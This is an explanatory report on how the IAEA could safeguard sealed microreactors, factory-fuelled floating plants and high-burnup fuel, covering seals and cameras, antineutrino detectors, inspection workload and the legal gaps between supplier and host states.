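A seal and a camera would satisfy the rule, and so would two different types of seal. Two identical cameras would not, because one fault or one trick could defeat both. The IAEA calls that arrangement a single system with backup. An electronic seal monitors a fibre-optic loop and logs every opening, but it needs a battery. A passive seal needs no power but cannot record when someone broke it. If inspectors cannot examine the underside of a vessel, they could also seal the vessel to a fixed structure to show that nobody has lifted it, as the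 IAEA does with some spent fuel containers.

With two systems, inspectors need to remeasure the material less often, and if only one fails, recovering may take less work. But under the IAEA's 2001 definitions, a dual system gives an "acceptable" result only if both devices have worked, both support the operator's declarations and neither shows signs of tampering. A broken seal or an interruption in the plant's lighting is enough to require follow-up.

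### How often would the record break?

Suppose a monitoring system has a 2% chance of failing in any given year. This figure is only an illustration, since real failure rates depend on the equipment and the site. The chance of at least one failure in ten years is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The chance that two independent systems both fail in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which comes to about 0.4% over ten years. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire or a long power cut, the chance of losing both in the same year rises nearly sixfold.

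| Time sealed | One system fails at least once | Both fail in the same year, if independent | Both fail in the same year, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 20 years | 33% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| 30 years | 45% | 1.2% | 6.7% |

Shared causes account for most of the last column, so making each device more reliable would help less than separating the devices' power supplies, cables and locations. The calculation also assumes someone notices a failure and repairs it within the year. Two brief failures in the same year might not overlap, but a device that failed unnoticed could leave the core with one layer of protection for much longer. Remote reports on the equipment's condition would reduce that risk.

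A second system also makes partial failures more common. The chance that at least one of two independent systems fails within ten years is 33%, compared with 18% for a single system. Inspectors would have more small problems to resolve but far fewer complete losses.

Some shared causes of failure are political. A government can disable every device at once by expelling inspectors or cutting off their data, and no choice of seals or cameras would prevent that.

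### After a break in the record

A broken seal does not prove that anyone removed fuel, but according to the IAEA, only verifying the material can finally resolve the anomaly. Inspectors can do this at a spent fuel pool by measuring the assemblies, but at a sealed core they have three difficult options.

Inspectors could ask the operator to open the vessel and then count the fuel directly, provided it was still in a form they could count. But the operator would lose months of output, and a site designed without fuel handling might not have the cranes and shielding needed to open the vessel.

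Inspectors could instead wait until the operator removes the fuel. If the record at an eVinci were interrupted in its second year, they would wait about six years, far longer than the three-month timeliness goal for plutonium in irradiated fuel. Until then, the IAEA might be unable to conclude that no diversion had occurred. Its current list of possible anomalies includes the failure to attain a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason", so an innocent equipment fault could still count against the state.

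The inspectors' remaining option is to measure the core from outside. This might show whether anyone had a chance to take fuel, though it could not identify individual pieces. Nobody can open a core while it is producing power, so if inspectors had an independent record of when the reactor ran during the gap, they could be fairly confident that the fuel stayed in place at those times. They would then need to explain only the shutdowns.

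Removing fuel might also change how the reactor behaves when it restarts. In an IAEA technique called a criticality check, a neutron detector in the core records how quickly the chain reaction grows after a small adjustment. Inspectors who know the design can compare the result with the reactor's expected behaviour. The designer of a sealed core would have to include a channel for the detector from the start.

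Terlizzi, Palmer and Stewart modelled diversion and misuse in a heat-pipe-cooled microreactor to find out how each would affect operation and whether monitoring a few key parameters could help inspectors. An American Nuclear Society (2025) conference programme lists work by a Brookhaven National Laboratory team that combined neutron modelling with machine learning for a similar purpose. Both approaches need an accurate model of the undisturbed core, so the check before closure would matter for them too.

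### Watching a reactor by its antineutrinos

The most ambitious way to monitor a sealed core from outside is to count the antineutrinos it emits. A fissioning nucleus usually splits into two fragments. Each fragment decays about three times and releases an antineutrino each time, so one fission produces about six. Antineutrinos pass through steel, concrete and rock almost unhindered, so an operator cannot hide them behind shielding.

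Antineutrinos also pass through detectors almost unhindered. The usual detector is a tank of hydrogen-rich liquid that gives off light when a charged particle crosses it. Very occasionally, an antineutrino strikes a hydrogen nucleus and produces a positron and a neutron. The positron causes a flash at once. The neutron drifts for 10 to 200 millionths of a second until another nucleus captures it, which causes a second flash a few centimetres away. This pair of flashes distinguishes antineutrinos from most other radiation, although neutrons created by cosmic rays can imitate it.

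The number of antineutrinos a detector counts depends on four main quantities:

counts per day ∝ detector mass × detector efficiency × reactor power ÷ distance²

Moving a detector from 25 to 100 metres away cuts the count by a factor of 16. The background from cosmic rays stays the same, so a distant detector has to be larger and usually underground.

The antineutrino count also depends on the fuel. A fission of uranium-235 produces about 50% more detectable antineutrinos than a fission of plutonium-239, and their energies are higher, according to *Colloquium*, a review of the field by Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2020). At constant power, the count therefore falls slowly as plutonium builds up and accounts for more of the fissions. Inspectors can use the count to estimate either the power or the fuel mixture if they know the other. To estimate both at once, they would need to detect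 enough antineutrinos to measure the energy spectrum.

Physicists have demonstrated much of this at large reactors. In the 1980s a Soviet team placed a half-tonne detector about 20 metres from a core at the Rovno power plant and recorded almost 1,000 antineutrinos a day. They could tell when the reactor started and stopped, follow its power, and see the count fall over 300 days as the fuel changed. A simpler 0.6-tonne detector at San Onofre in California produced similar results between 2003 and 2008 without constant attention.

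The San Onofre detector also fell well short of its design estimate. Before it was ready, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues estimated in *Nuclear Reactor Safeguards and Monitoring with Antineutrino Detectors* that a one-tonne detector there would count 2,740 antineutrinos a day. The 0.6-tonne detector counted about 500 a day, less than a third of what that estimate implies for its size.

### Could a detector notice missing plutonium?

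Bernstein, Wang and colleagues also calculated the chance of detecting a diversion in which the operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor replaces fuel containing 8 kg of plutonium with fresh fuel. If inspectors knew the initial fuel and the fission rate precisely, a one-tonne detector 10 metres away would have an 82% chance of revealing the diversion within 30 days and a 99.8% chance within 90.

These probabilities look much too high. By the study's own rule of thumb, the swap would change the count by only about 0.15%. At 10,000 counts a day, the statistical error after 90 days is about 0.1%, so the change would be roughly 1.4 standard deviations, while reliable detection usually requires 3.3. The calculation could reach 99.8% only if the test allowed many false alarms. The later estimate by Bernstein, Baldwin and colleagues, that a detector could register a change of roughly 50 kg, is more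 plausible.

In a small core, eight kilograms of plutonium would be a larger share of the fissile material, so replacing it with uranium would change the antineutrino count by several per cent. But the reactor would produce far fewer antineutrinos, so inspectors would need much longer to detect the change.

The most comparable demonstration is Nucifer, a French detector that ran 7 metres from the core of OSIRIS, a 70-megawatt research reactor. With 0.8 tonnes of liquid, it counted almost 300 antineutrinos a day against a background about four times as large, and its counts still showed whether the reactor was running and at what power. The table scales this performance to a one-tonne detector 10 metres from smaller reactors, assuming that the background per tonne is the same and that inspectors know it exactly.

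| Thermal power | Example | Antineutrinos counted per day | Time to tell that the reactor is on (three standard deviations) | Time to measure its power to 10% (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 megawatts | NuCube's NuSun | 8 | 7 months | more than 6 years |
| 10 megawatts | U-Battery | 26 | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| 15 megawatts | eVinci | 39 | 9 days | 3 months |
| 45 megawatts | Kronos, highest power | 118 | 1 day | 12 days |

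For the eVinci, such a detector could just about measure power usefully within the three-month timeliness goal. It could confirm that the reactor had run for most of that period, but it might miss a shutdown of a few days. It would be nearly useless for a 3-megawatt reactor, and none of these reactors would produce enough counts for inspectors to detect a few kilograms of missing plutonium in time.

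Newer detectors should do better. PROSPECT, a four-tonne American detector divided into many segments, reduced the background to about the same level as the antineutrino signal at a research reactor, with almost no overhead shielding. If a microreactor is buried, a detector might fit beside it, where the ground would shield it from cosmic rays. But the background does not fall when the reactor is smaller, so a detector that works well at tens of megawatts may still perform poorly at three megawatts.

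### What safeguards specialists thought

*Nu Tools* (Akindele, Bowden and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, reports interviews with 41 specialists about whether antineutrino detectors would be useful in practice. The specialists included safeguards practitioners, people from reactor companies and policy experts. Most of the interviewers worked on neutrinos themselves, which makes the sceptical answers they reported more convincing.

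The safeguards specialists saw no particular role for neutrino detectors at the great majority of reactors now under IAEA safeguards. Counting fuel and sealing the core already work there, and nobody needs to measure power or burnup continuously. Many interviewees also thought that neutrino physicists had developed the technology without learning enough about what inspectors need.

Cost was a common objection. A demonstration detector cost about $1 million to $5 million, while the IAEA spent around $100,000 on equipment per reactor site over five years. Even the cheapest detector would take about 50 years of a site's equipment budget. A state or company might pay for it, but the IAEA would typically still have to maintain it and train people to interpret the data. Inspectors would also want to see a full-scale prototype work under realistic conditions before planning to rely on one.

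Interviewees were more interested in advanced reactors, where the existing methods have gaps. The same detector could work with many core designs, and it needs no connection to the plant's pipes or controls. A company could include space for one in its plans and might find it easier to sell the reactor abroad. Akindele and colleagues also suggest that a detector could help recover a lost record. They give these rough sizes for different distances:

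| Distance from reactor | Detector mass | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 metres | 1–10 tonnes | Power, fissile content and burnup |
| About 1 kilometre | 10–100 tonnes | Power, or confirmation of a shutdown |
| About 10 kilometres | 100–1,000 tonnes | Whether any reactor above a certain power is running |

These figures apply to much larger reactors. Scaling from Nucifer gives an estimate of about four antineutrinos a day for a ten-tonne detector 100 metres from an eVinci. To monitor a microreactor, inspectors would need to put the detector almost next to it, where space might be limited and the operator might object to giving them access.

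A different detection method may eventually allow smaller instruments. Antineutrinos can also bounce off a whole nucleus, and in a heavy material such as germanium this happens about 100 times as often per kilogram as the reaction with hydrogen. The recoil is extremely faint, and Akindele and colleagues judged in 2021 that the method was not yet good enough to monitor reactors.

### Heat and neutrons

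Inspectors can measure a reactor's power more cheaply with conventional instruments. The IAEA already does this at some research reactors, mostly by measuring the coolant's flow and temperature:

thermal power = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Monitoring a reactor's power lets inspectors set an upper limit on how much plutonium it could have made, and may reveal that the operator has irradiated undeclared targets. According to Akindele and colleagues, 40 of the world's 222 operating research reactors have a thermal power above 10 megawatts, the level at which plutonium production becomes a significant concern. Several microreactors would be in the same range. In its guidance, the IAEA asks designers to allow for power monitoring in small reactors.

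The method would need some changes for the eVinci, which has no pumped coolant in its core. Its heat pipes carry energy away by evaporating sodium at one end and condensing it at the other. Inspectors could measure the heat on the power-generation side, but they would have to check that no heat was leaving by another route.

A neutron monitor outside the reactor's shielding gives a separate indication of power. It responds quickly and could record short shutdowns that an antineutrino detector would miss. But its reading depends on the material between it and the core, so an operator could change the signal by adding or removing shielding. If inspectors combined the monitor's reading with a heat measurement, the operator would have to falsify both consistently.

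Gamma-ray and neutron detectors can also detect irradiated fuel passing through hatches and gateways. During a shutdown, when power monitors cannot confirm that the core is closed, these detectors would work alongside the seals and cameras. They would be less useful just after the first loading, because fresh uranium gives off little radiation and is easy to shield.

### The U-Battery assessment

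In *International Safeguards for Microreactors*, Wootan, Schanfein and colleagues assessed how easily the IAEA could safeguard the U-Battery, a gas-cooled microreactor developed by the enrichment company Urenco. It would produce 10 megawatts of heat and 4 megawatts of electricity, and NucNet's *U-Battery* gives its design life as 30 years. The assessment covered how the reactor's small amount of nuclear material, long refuelling intervals and sealed storage would affect inspections, and how design changes could help.

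The small amount of material makes plutonium easier to account for. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues estimate that a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor using natural uranium makes about 2 kg of fissile plutonium a year. The U-Battery should make less, because its fuel is more enriched and contains less uranium-238 for each fission, so it would need at least four years to produce a significant quantity. A 10% error in the power record would add at most about 0.8 kg of uncertainty to a calculated 8 kg of plutonium. In a large molten salt reactor, even a 1% error can exceed a significant quantity.

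An accurate power history shows how much plutonium the fuel should contain, but not whether someone opened the vessel during a shutdown and removed the fuel. The U-Battery's fuel is in hexagonal blocks, which inspectors could count at the next refuelling. To avoid opening the vessel before then, the designers would need to provide places for two different kinds of seal, a clear view for cameras, separate backup power, and access to measure the reactor's heat and neutrons.

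## What changes when reactors are transportable, remote and numerous?

Inspectors who will not see a core again for years have to verify it before the vessel closes. If a company fuels the reactor in a factory and ships it sealed, inspectors have to verify the core at the factory, which may be in a country that does not have to admit them.

The IAEA's *Legal and Institutional Issues of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes two ways to export a transportable reactor. The supplier can ship the reactor and its fuel separately, so that inspectors can count the fuel on site as they do at an ordinary plant. Or it can load the fuel, test the reactor and ship it ready to run. Maheras (2026), in *Microreactor Risk Informed Transportation*, argues that to be deployed quickly and affordably, microreactors must be delivered with fresh fuel inside and returned with the spent fuel still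 in them.

### From the factory to the customer and back

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has designed a floating plant for export that would make this journey. *Features of Application of IAEA Safeguards During Refueling of Spent Fuel*, by Tagirova, Malev and colleagues, gives the designers' view of how inspectors could verify it. The vessel carries two RITM-200M reactors that together supply 100 megawatts of electricity. A Russian facility loads the fuel and starts the reactors for the first time. A heavy-lift ship then takes the plant to its host country, where it runs for up to ten years before returning to Russia for refuelling.

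The table shows what happens if the host is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| Stage | Responsible state | What the IAEA may verify | Where the record can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuelling and testing | Supplier | Nothing by right; the loading, if the supplier agrees | No inspector sees the fuel go in |
| Delivery | Supplier, until the host takes over | Little, unless the supplier has agreed to seals | Seals fail during the voyage |
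| Arrival | Host | Documents, any seals, the plant's exterior and surroundings | Nobody can count the fuel |
| Operation | Host, whoever owns the plant | Seals, cameras, reactor power | Equipment fails and inspectors cannot remeasure the core |
| Return and unloading | Host, until the supplier takes over | Seals before departure; nothing by right in the supplier's country | Nobody compares the fuel that comes out with the fuel that went in |

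Under the IAEA's 1972 template for safeguards agreements, the host becomes responsible for the fuel by the time it arrives. The two governments can agree on an earlier handover. A country does not become responsible merely because the fuel passes through its waters or travels on a ship flying its flag.

The host state has to tell the IAEA about the plant well before it arrives. The IAEA considered it reasonable to expect design information as soon as a state decides to import a reactor, as it does when a state decides to build one. The host must also give advance notice of nuclear material imports above one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. At just under 20% enrichment, one effective kilogram is about 25 kg of uranium, so almost any complete core would exceed the threshold.

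### The gap at the factory

The host has to account for fuel it has never seen and cannot reach. The supplier has handled the fuel, but as a nuclear-weapon state it can leave the factory off the list of sites it offers for inspection, or remove it from the list at any time. Mayhew (2024) asks in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors* who would give the IAEA the early design information that the host owes it. Many of the designers are private start-ups in weapon states, and most reactor developers either do not know about safeguards requirements or are not considering them. Williams (2023) warns in *Systems Engineering for International Nuclear Safeguards* that design details could also get lost between supplier and host.

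The weapon states' duties to report exports differ too. Under their voluntary offer agreements, China and Russia must give advance notice only of nuclear material from facilities the IAEA has selected. France and the United Kingdom must give notice of material from any facility they have offered, and the United States of all its exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. All five have separately promised to report certain exports and imports. Inspectors learn from these notices that fuel is coming, but the notices do not confirm how much is in the core.

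In a 2013 study, the IAEA concluded that a transportable plant has "nothing distinctive" about it from the point of view of safeguards. The same legal agreements apply to any reactor, but in practice an imported reactor that arrives sealed is quite different from one that workers assemble and fuel in front of inspectors. In the same study, the IAEA recommended that a nuclear-weapon state let it verify an export reactor's design during construction.

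If inspectors do not verify the fuel loaded at a factory in a weapon state, the main concern is what the host country might do later, because the weapon state has little reason to hold back fuel from an export for its own weapons. If fuel turned out to be missing, the host could claim that the factory had never loaded it, and inspectors would have no figure of their own to test the claim. They would also have no independent assurance that the vessel did not contain undeclared uranium targets for making plutonium.

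The gap would not exist if the factory were in a non-nuclear-weapon state such as Canada or South Korea, where the IAEA would have the right to inspect the fuel. *INPRO's activities in transportable nuclear power plants* (Bychkov and Sayin, 2024) reports that South Korean companies are working on a barge for the Danish company Seaborg's molten salt reactor.

A similar gap opens when the reactor returns to Russia. The plutonium in its spent fuel formed in the host country and is under safeguards there, but Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, has promised only to report that the fuel has arrived. Tagirova and colleagues expect any check during unloading to cover only documents, and consider even that unnecessary if seals and cameras show that nobody reached the fuel. But if the seals or cameras had failed in the sixth year, the unloading would be the first chance to count the fuel, and inspectors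 would need Russia's permission to attend.

The host country may also be unable to send the reactor back at the end of its life. In 2013 most supplier countries would not take back spent fuel for permanent disposal. NRIC's *Introductory Review of the Maritime Nuclear Regulatory Landscape* (2025), an American study, lists the end of a floating plant's life as an area that still needs clearer rules. If the supplier refused to take the plant back, the host would be left with a sealed core containing plutonium, and inspectors would have to keep monitoring it.

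### Verifying the fuel before it leaves

The most direct remedy is for the supplier to let inspectors watch the loading. Tagirova and colleagues say Russia could allow this under a special agreement with the IAEA. Inspectors could weigh each fuel assembly and compare its markings with the factory's records. They should also measure its radiation, because a dummy assembly could have the right markings and weight. They have to do all this before the first test run, which makes the fuel much more radioactive and harder to handle.

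Inspectors could seal the reactor before shipment. Intact seals would show that nobody had opened it on the way, but inspectors would still need to have checked the fuel during loading to know that the declaration was correct. The seals would also have to withstand a long sea voyage. *Gap Analysis of Advanced Reactor Construction and Safeguards Implementation* (Ball, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) suggests taking inventory before the core becomes inaccessible and again after the seal is broken. For the Russian design, inspectors would have to take both inventories in Russia.

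Verification on arrival is a weaker substitute. Inspectors could check the seals and the reactor's identity, measure radiation outside it, and compare its start-up behaviour with the design, but none of this would let them count the fuel. The Russian vessel has no fuel store and no equipment for lifting the reactor lid, which makes diversion harder but also prevents inspectors from opening the core. They could still carry out the annual inventory check, but the designers say this would mostly involve reading documents.

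A supplier agreement could legally require access at the factory. Kuchinov, Lysenko and Khlopkov (2022), in *International Legal Interaction Between the State of Manufacture and the Host State*, propose that the supplier own and operate a floating plant throughout its life. The host would still have to accept safeguards because the fuel would be on its territory. But the proposal would exempt the plant from local jurisdiction and strictly limit boarding by local staff, so the host could be responsible for a vessel its officials could hardly enter. Kuchinov and colleagues therefore want the agreement to cover visits by host officials and IAEA inspectors.

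*Challenges and Notional Solutions for the Application of Agency Safeguards*, by Burkart and Adams of the US State Department, concludes that a sealed reactor needs safeguards at both the factory and the site, including at every refuelling. This looks right, because only the factory check can establish what is in the core. A customer could insist on a factory check before signing a contract. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main exporting countries, has required most buyers to have comprehensive safeguards, but that condition does not give inspectors access to the seller's factory.

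### Reactors at sea

The world's first floating nuclear power plant, Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, has not tested any of these arrangements. Tugs took it from Murmansk through Russian Arctic waters to the port of Pevek, where it was supplying power as of 2024. It never left Russian jurisdiction, so no host country had to place it under safeguards. The Tagirova paper adds that no RITM reactor had been under IAEA safeguards, although Russia uses them in icebreakers.

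An exported plant would pass through other countries' waters. The IAEA recommends an agreement with each transit state if the reactor travels with fuel inside. Governments would first have to decide whether to treat a fuelled reactor as an operable reactor or as a package of fuel. Khartabil's *IAEA Activities in Transportable Nuclear Power Plants* notes that there is no regulatory framework for moving fuelled reactors too large for the standard packages, and no design code for ships that carry reactors with irradiated fuel. These are mainly safety problems, but inspectors would also be unable to reach a reactor stranded by a transit dispute.

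A plant that moves between several host countries creates more paperwork. In *International transfer and operation of floating nuclear power plants*, Dimech, Tepper and colleagues (2024) from Australia's safeguards office warn of complex reporting duties under both IAEA agreements and bilateral nuclear treaties, and see no single simple solution. If a plant served three countries in turn before going home, responsibility for its fuel would pass from one state to another four times. A non-nuclear-weapon state must notify the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares nuclear material for export, which is manageable for a plant that moves every few years.

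It would not suit a nuclear-powered merchant ship that stopped at a new port every week if each stop counted as a transfer. The template's rule about flags and transit covers nuclear material carried as cargo, not a reactor that powers the ship. The flag state could take responsibility because the ship is under its jurisdiction, but the owner, the operator and the ports might all be in other countries. Inspectors would also have to plan their visits around the ship's route.

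Design verification also has to change, because a plant's location is part of its design information. For a floating plant, inspectors could verify the vessel once at the shipyard, then check the surroundings at each new mooring for cranes, shielded rooms or other equipment for handling fuel. Tagirova and colleagues suggest treating the reactor compartment as the material balance area, which would then travel with the vessel. The plant would also return to Russia for factory repairs at least every ten years, and inspectors would have to check afterwards that nobody had changed the design.

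Satellite images could help between visits. *Applying Safeguards to Floating Nuclear Power Plants via Commercial Satellite Imagery* (2025) identifies visible signs of activity at each stage of a plant's life, from construction to decommissioning, and rates how easily three types of imagery would reveal them. The Russian designers expect that satellites could spot refuelling equipment beside the plant, but a satellite would have to pass over while the equipment was there. Xinhua reports that the IAEA acquired just over 2,800 commercial images in 2025, which would be fewer than three for each of 1,000 reactors.

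In August 2026 the IAEA launched ATLAS (Atomic Technologies Licensed for Applications at Sea), an initiative on floating nuclear plants and nuclear-powered merchant ships. Twenty-six countries signed a statement of support, according to World Nuclear News' *Multinational support for ATLAS maritime nuclear initiative*. The trade site Ship Universe reports that six project groups will cover subjects including safeguards and maritime law. Kwong and Dalton (2026), in *A Nuclear Odyssey at Sea*, warn that the IAEA and the International Maritime Organization still approach the subject through their separate missions, which could leave important issues unaddressed. ATLAS is too new to have produced a tested way of safeguarding a ship.

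### Microreactors on land

The microreactors that Maheras lists raise the same factory-fuelling problem. According to Utility Dive, none was in commercial operation as of spring 2025, although the US Department of Defense hoped to have a reactor working at Idaho National Laboratory in 2026 under Project Pele. American rules had traditionally treated a reactor as "in operation" once it contained fuel, which made it awkward to fuel and test one at a factory.

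An American prototype could show whether a fuelled reactor can be transported safely, but it might give the IAEA no experience of safeguarding one. Work on the factories has so far concerned national controls. For example, the August 2026 meeting programme published by ANS (2026) lists a Sandia talk on material accounting and physical protection at a microreactor factory.

Some companies have a commercial reason to involve the IAEA earlier. Mayhew reports that Westinghouse considered safeguards from the start of its eVinci design and judged in 2023 that the net effect on its business was positive. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute says its SMART100 will be the first small modular reactor to have a formal safeguards report submitted to the IAEA, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design*. But the IAEA cannot endorse designs, and when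 Mayhew wrote, no government required early safeguards planning for a license.

### How many visits would a large fleet need?

The IAEA must apply safeguards to every reactor, however small, in a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, according to the agency's *Safeguarding the Nuclear Future*. The number of visits therefore depends more on the number of sites than on the amount of nuclear material. The table shows how many visits it would take to cover 1,000 megawatts of electrical capacity if each plant had its own site. Four visits a year is the full schedule for a light-water reactor.

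| Plant | Output per plant (megawatts) | Plants needed | Visits a year, four per plant | Visits a year, one per plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Small modular reactor | 250 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Russian floating plant | 100 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| eVinci | 5 | 200 | 800 | 200 |

A large reactor like the one at San Onofre makes about 30 significant quantities of plutonium a year, so inspectors who visit four times a year cover seven or eight significant quantities per visit. A U-Battery microreactor would make at most a quarter of a significant quantity a year. Even if inspectors visited only once a year, they would make at least four visits for each significant quantity produced, about 30 times as many as at the large reactor.

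The high case in the IAEA's September 2026 nuclear power projections includes 284 gigawatts from small modular reactors by 2060. *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026) converts this into 946 reactors of 300 megawatts or 1,136 of 250 megawatts. The low case implies 400 to 480 reactors. The world had 413 operable power reactors of all sizes at the end of 2025.

If every small reactor in the high case needed four visits a year, inspectors would make about 3,800 to 4,500 visits annually on top of the nearly 3,000 field verifications they made worldwide in 2025. One annual visit per reactor would still add about a third to the 2025 total. Two cameras per reactor would require roughly 1,900 to 2,300 cameras, more than the nearly 1,400 the agency maintained in 2025.

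The IAEA had a core group of about 275 regularly deployed inspectors around 2022. At the 2025 rate of about 11 verifications per core inspector, visiting every small reactor once a year would take roughly 90 to 100 more inspectors, and four visits a year would take about 350 to 420 more. Yet the agency's regular budget has grown little beyond inflation since the 1980s, according to Mayhew.

These figures probably overstate the load from reactors of this size. Some will be in nuclear-weapon states, several may share a site and be inspected in one visit, and the IAEA can inspect less often where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. But the conversion leaves out very small reactors. If five-megawatt units supplied a tenth of the projected 284 gigawatts, there would be about 5,700 of them. *International Safeguards for Microreactors* warns that widespread use of microreactors could take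 far more safeguards resources than the same capacity at large plants.

### When a remote site loses its data link

Remote monitoring could replace many routine visits. Cameras, electronic seals and power monitors would send encrypted data to the IAEA, and inspectors would travel mainly to maintain equipment or investigate a problem. According to Mayhew, the agency decided in the 1980s that unattended monitoring was worthwhile if it paid for itself within three years by reducing inspectors' work. By that rule, a system that replaced three of four annual visits could cost as much as nine visits. Monitoring is easiest to justify at remote sites because visits there are expensive, but Williams notes that the plants that often have reliable data connections are large conventional ones.

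If the data link fails, instruments with their own power and enough memory can keep recording, and inspectors can collect the data later and confirm that nobody opened the reactor. They cannot give a timely warning until then, but if the stored data are intact, a week without transmission matters little because the goal is to detect diversion of plutonium in irradiated fuel within three months. If the power also fails or the memory fills up, inspectors face the same problem as after any other gap in the monitoring record of a sealed core.

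The operator of an off-grid microreactor has to shut it down before opening the vessel, and the shutdown may cut power to both the cameras and the data link. The monitoring equipment therefore needs batteries that outlast a long shutdown, and someone has to replace them even if the reactor normally runs without staff.

Small interruptions would also add up across a fleet. If 1,000 sites each had a link that worked 99% of the time, about ten would be out of contact at any given time. If each site lost its link once a year for long enough to require a visit, inspectors would have to make 1,000 extra trips a year, a third of the 2025 total. The IAEA could set a maximum length of silence before it sends someone, but a state that knew the limit could stay within it. A second link by another route would help more, provided the two links did not depend on the same satellite company.

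Ball and colleagues point out that remoteness makes diversion slower and more expensive, but also makes inspections more expensive and short-notice visits less effective. If inspectors need a chartered aircraft or a visa, the state may know days ahead that they are coming. A few days might be enough to remove undeclared targets from around a reactor, but would not help a state replace fuel it had already sent for reprocessing. Visits with some notice could therefore still reveal a missing core if inspectors had a way to detect it. Ball and colleagues add that a small reactor gives off about as much heat as other equipment at remote sites, so satellites may not show whether it is running.

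### Inspecting a sample of the fleet

The IAEA could also visit a random selection of identical reactors each year. If a state has 100 of them and inspectors visit 20, the chance that they visit at least one from which fuel has been taken depends on how many reactors the state had to open. The table assumes that a visit always reveals the removal.

| Reactors opened to obtain one significant quantity | Chance of detection within a year |
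|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 84% |

Sampling therefore works best when each core contains much less than a significant quantity. A state would have to open at least four U-Batteries to collect 8 kg of plutonium after their first year, though after several more years one might contain enough. A new eVinci core would probably hold about one significant quantity of uranium-235 or more, so inspectors would have to visit 95 of the 100 reactors to have a 95% chance of detecting a single removal. For reactors like these, sampling could supplement seals and remote monitoring but not replace them.

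The IAEA also has to reach a conclusion about each country, so it cannot treat a worldwide fleet as one group. If 25 countries had four reactors each and the IAEA made 20 visits a year, at least five countries would receive no visit that year.

Identical, movable reactors would also offer a new way to cheat. A state could show inspectors the same intact reactor at two sites under different serial numbers, much as it might borrow fuel from another plant for an inspection. To prevent this, inspectors would need to mark each reactor with something hard to copy, such as an IAEA seal whose number and fine markings they had recorded at the factory. They would also need to visit several sites on the same day from time to time.

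## Does dilute, highly radioactive fuel need precise accounting?

Some reactor designers and laboratory researchers think inspectors can accept a rough figure for the plutonium in pebbles and molten salt if they control the fuel's movement, because the fuel is so hard to steal or use. The plutonium is spread thinly through graphite or salt, so anyone who wanted a significant quantity would have to move a large amount of material and process it chemically. Radiation also makes the fuel dangerous to handle.

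The argument is fairly strong for theft but much weaker for diversion by states. It also fails for most fresh fuel, which gives off little radiation and in many new designs is HALEU.

### The case for self-protecting fuel

According to Kovacic and colleagues, new pebble-bed reactors are designed to burn their fuel to about 160 gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t), compared with about 45 for light-water reactors. They conclude that an adversary would find it very difficult to accumulate a large amount of plutonium because each pebble holds so little.

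High burnup also changes the mixture of isotopes. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* argues that at 150 to 200 GWd/t the plutonium becomes unattractive for direct use in weapons and the remaining uranium unattractive as feed for an enrichment plant. Forsberg and Kadak (2024), in *Safeguards and Security for High-Burnup TRISO Pebble Bed Spent Fuel and Reactors*, see a technical case for ending safeguards on such spent fuel. They would keep safeguards on fresh and partly burnt fuel, and want inspectors to identify unconventional pebbles that might contain depleted uranium.

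The IAEA's 1972 template allows safeguards to end once material has been diluted until it is no longer usable, or has become practicably irrecoverable. But this test is hard to meet. The IAEA keeps ordinary spent fuel under safeguards even in an underground repository, where it would be far harder to recover than pebbles in a storage bin.

American regulators already accept a form of the self-protection argument for ordinary reactors. Hogue, Gibbs and colleagues (2021) explain in *Domestic Safeguards Material Control and Accountancy Considerations for Molten Salt Reactors* that the plutonium in spent fuel would normally require the strictest accounting rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exempts light-water reactors from those rules because their fuel assemblies are large, heavy and highly radioactive, which makes theft unlikely. The plants must defend against sabotage but not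 against the commission's standard theft scenario.

### A thief and a state face different obstacles

Lance Kim, a safeguards specialist, thinks reactor developers often confuse the two threats. In *Safeguards-by-design for advanced nuclear systems* (2017), prepared with support from Southern Company, a reactor developer's parent group, he suggests that developers are reluctant to see themselves as the potential enemy. They readily understand equipment failures and attacks by outsiders. But some advertise a design's resistance to proliferation without explaining how inspectors would verify that nobody had diverted its fuel.

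The table applies the main obstacles to a PBMR-sized pebble-bed reactor.

| Obstacle | For a thief | For a state that controls the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk: about 14 tonnes of spent pebbles for 8 kg of plutonium | Many loads to carry past guards | About 20 weeks of the plant's normal discharge |
| Radiation | Possibly fatal without heavy shielding | The plant already has shielding and remote handling |
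| Chemical processing | Needs a secret plant and specialists | The state could build the plant in advance |
| Time | Ends when guards respond | Could be years if inspectors notice nothing |

Kim points out that operators of molten salt reactors need remotely controlled equipment to maintain radioactive parts, and that a state could use the same equipment to remove fuel or install something undeclared. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor this equipment too.

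Radiation also becomes less of an obstacle over time. After 90 years, an eighth of the caesium-137 in spent fuel remains, along with nearly all the plutonium-239. A thief is unlikely to wait that long, but a country might store spent pebbles for generations and change its intentions in the meantime.

Chemical processing is a real but not absolute obstacle, especially for TRISO fuel, whose coatings are designed to keep everything in. American and German laboratories worked on reprocessing coated-particle fuel decades ago, when they expected to recycle its uranium and thorium. A state without the necessary plants would need longer than the IAEA assumes in its timeliness goals, but inspectors cannot be sure that a state has no such plants.

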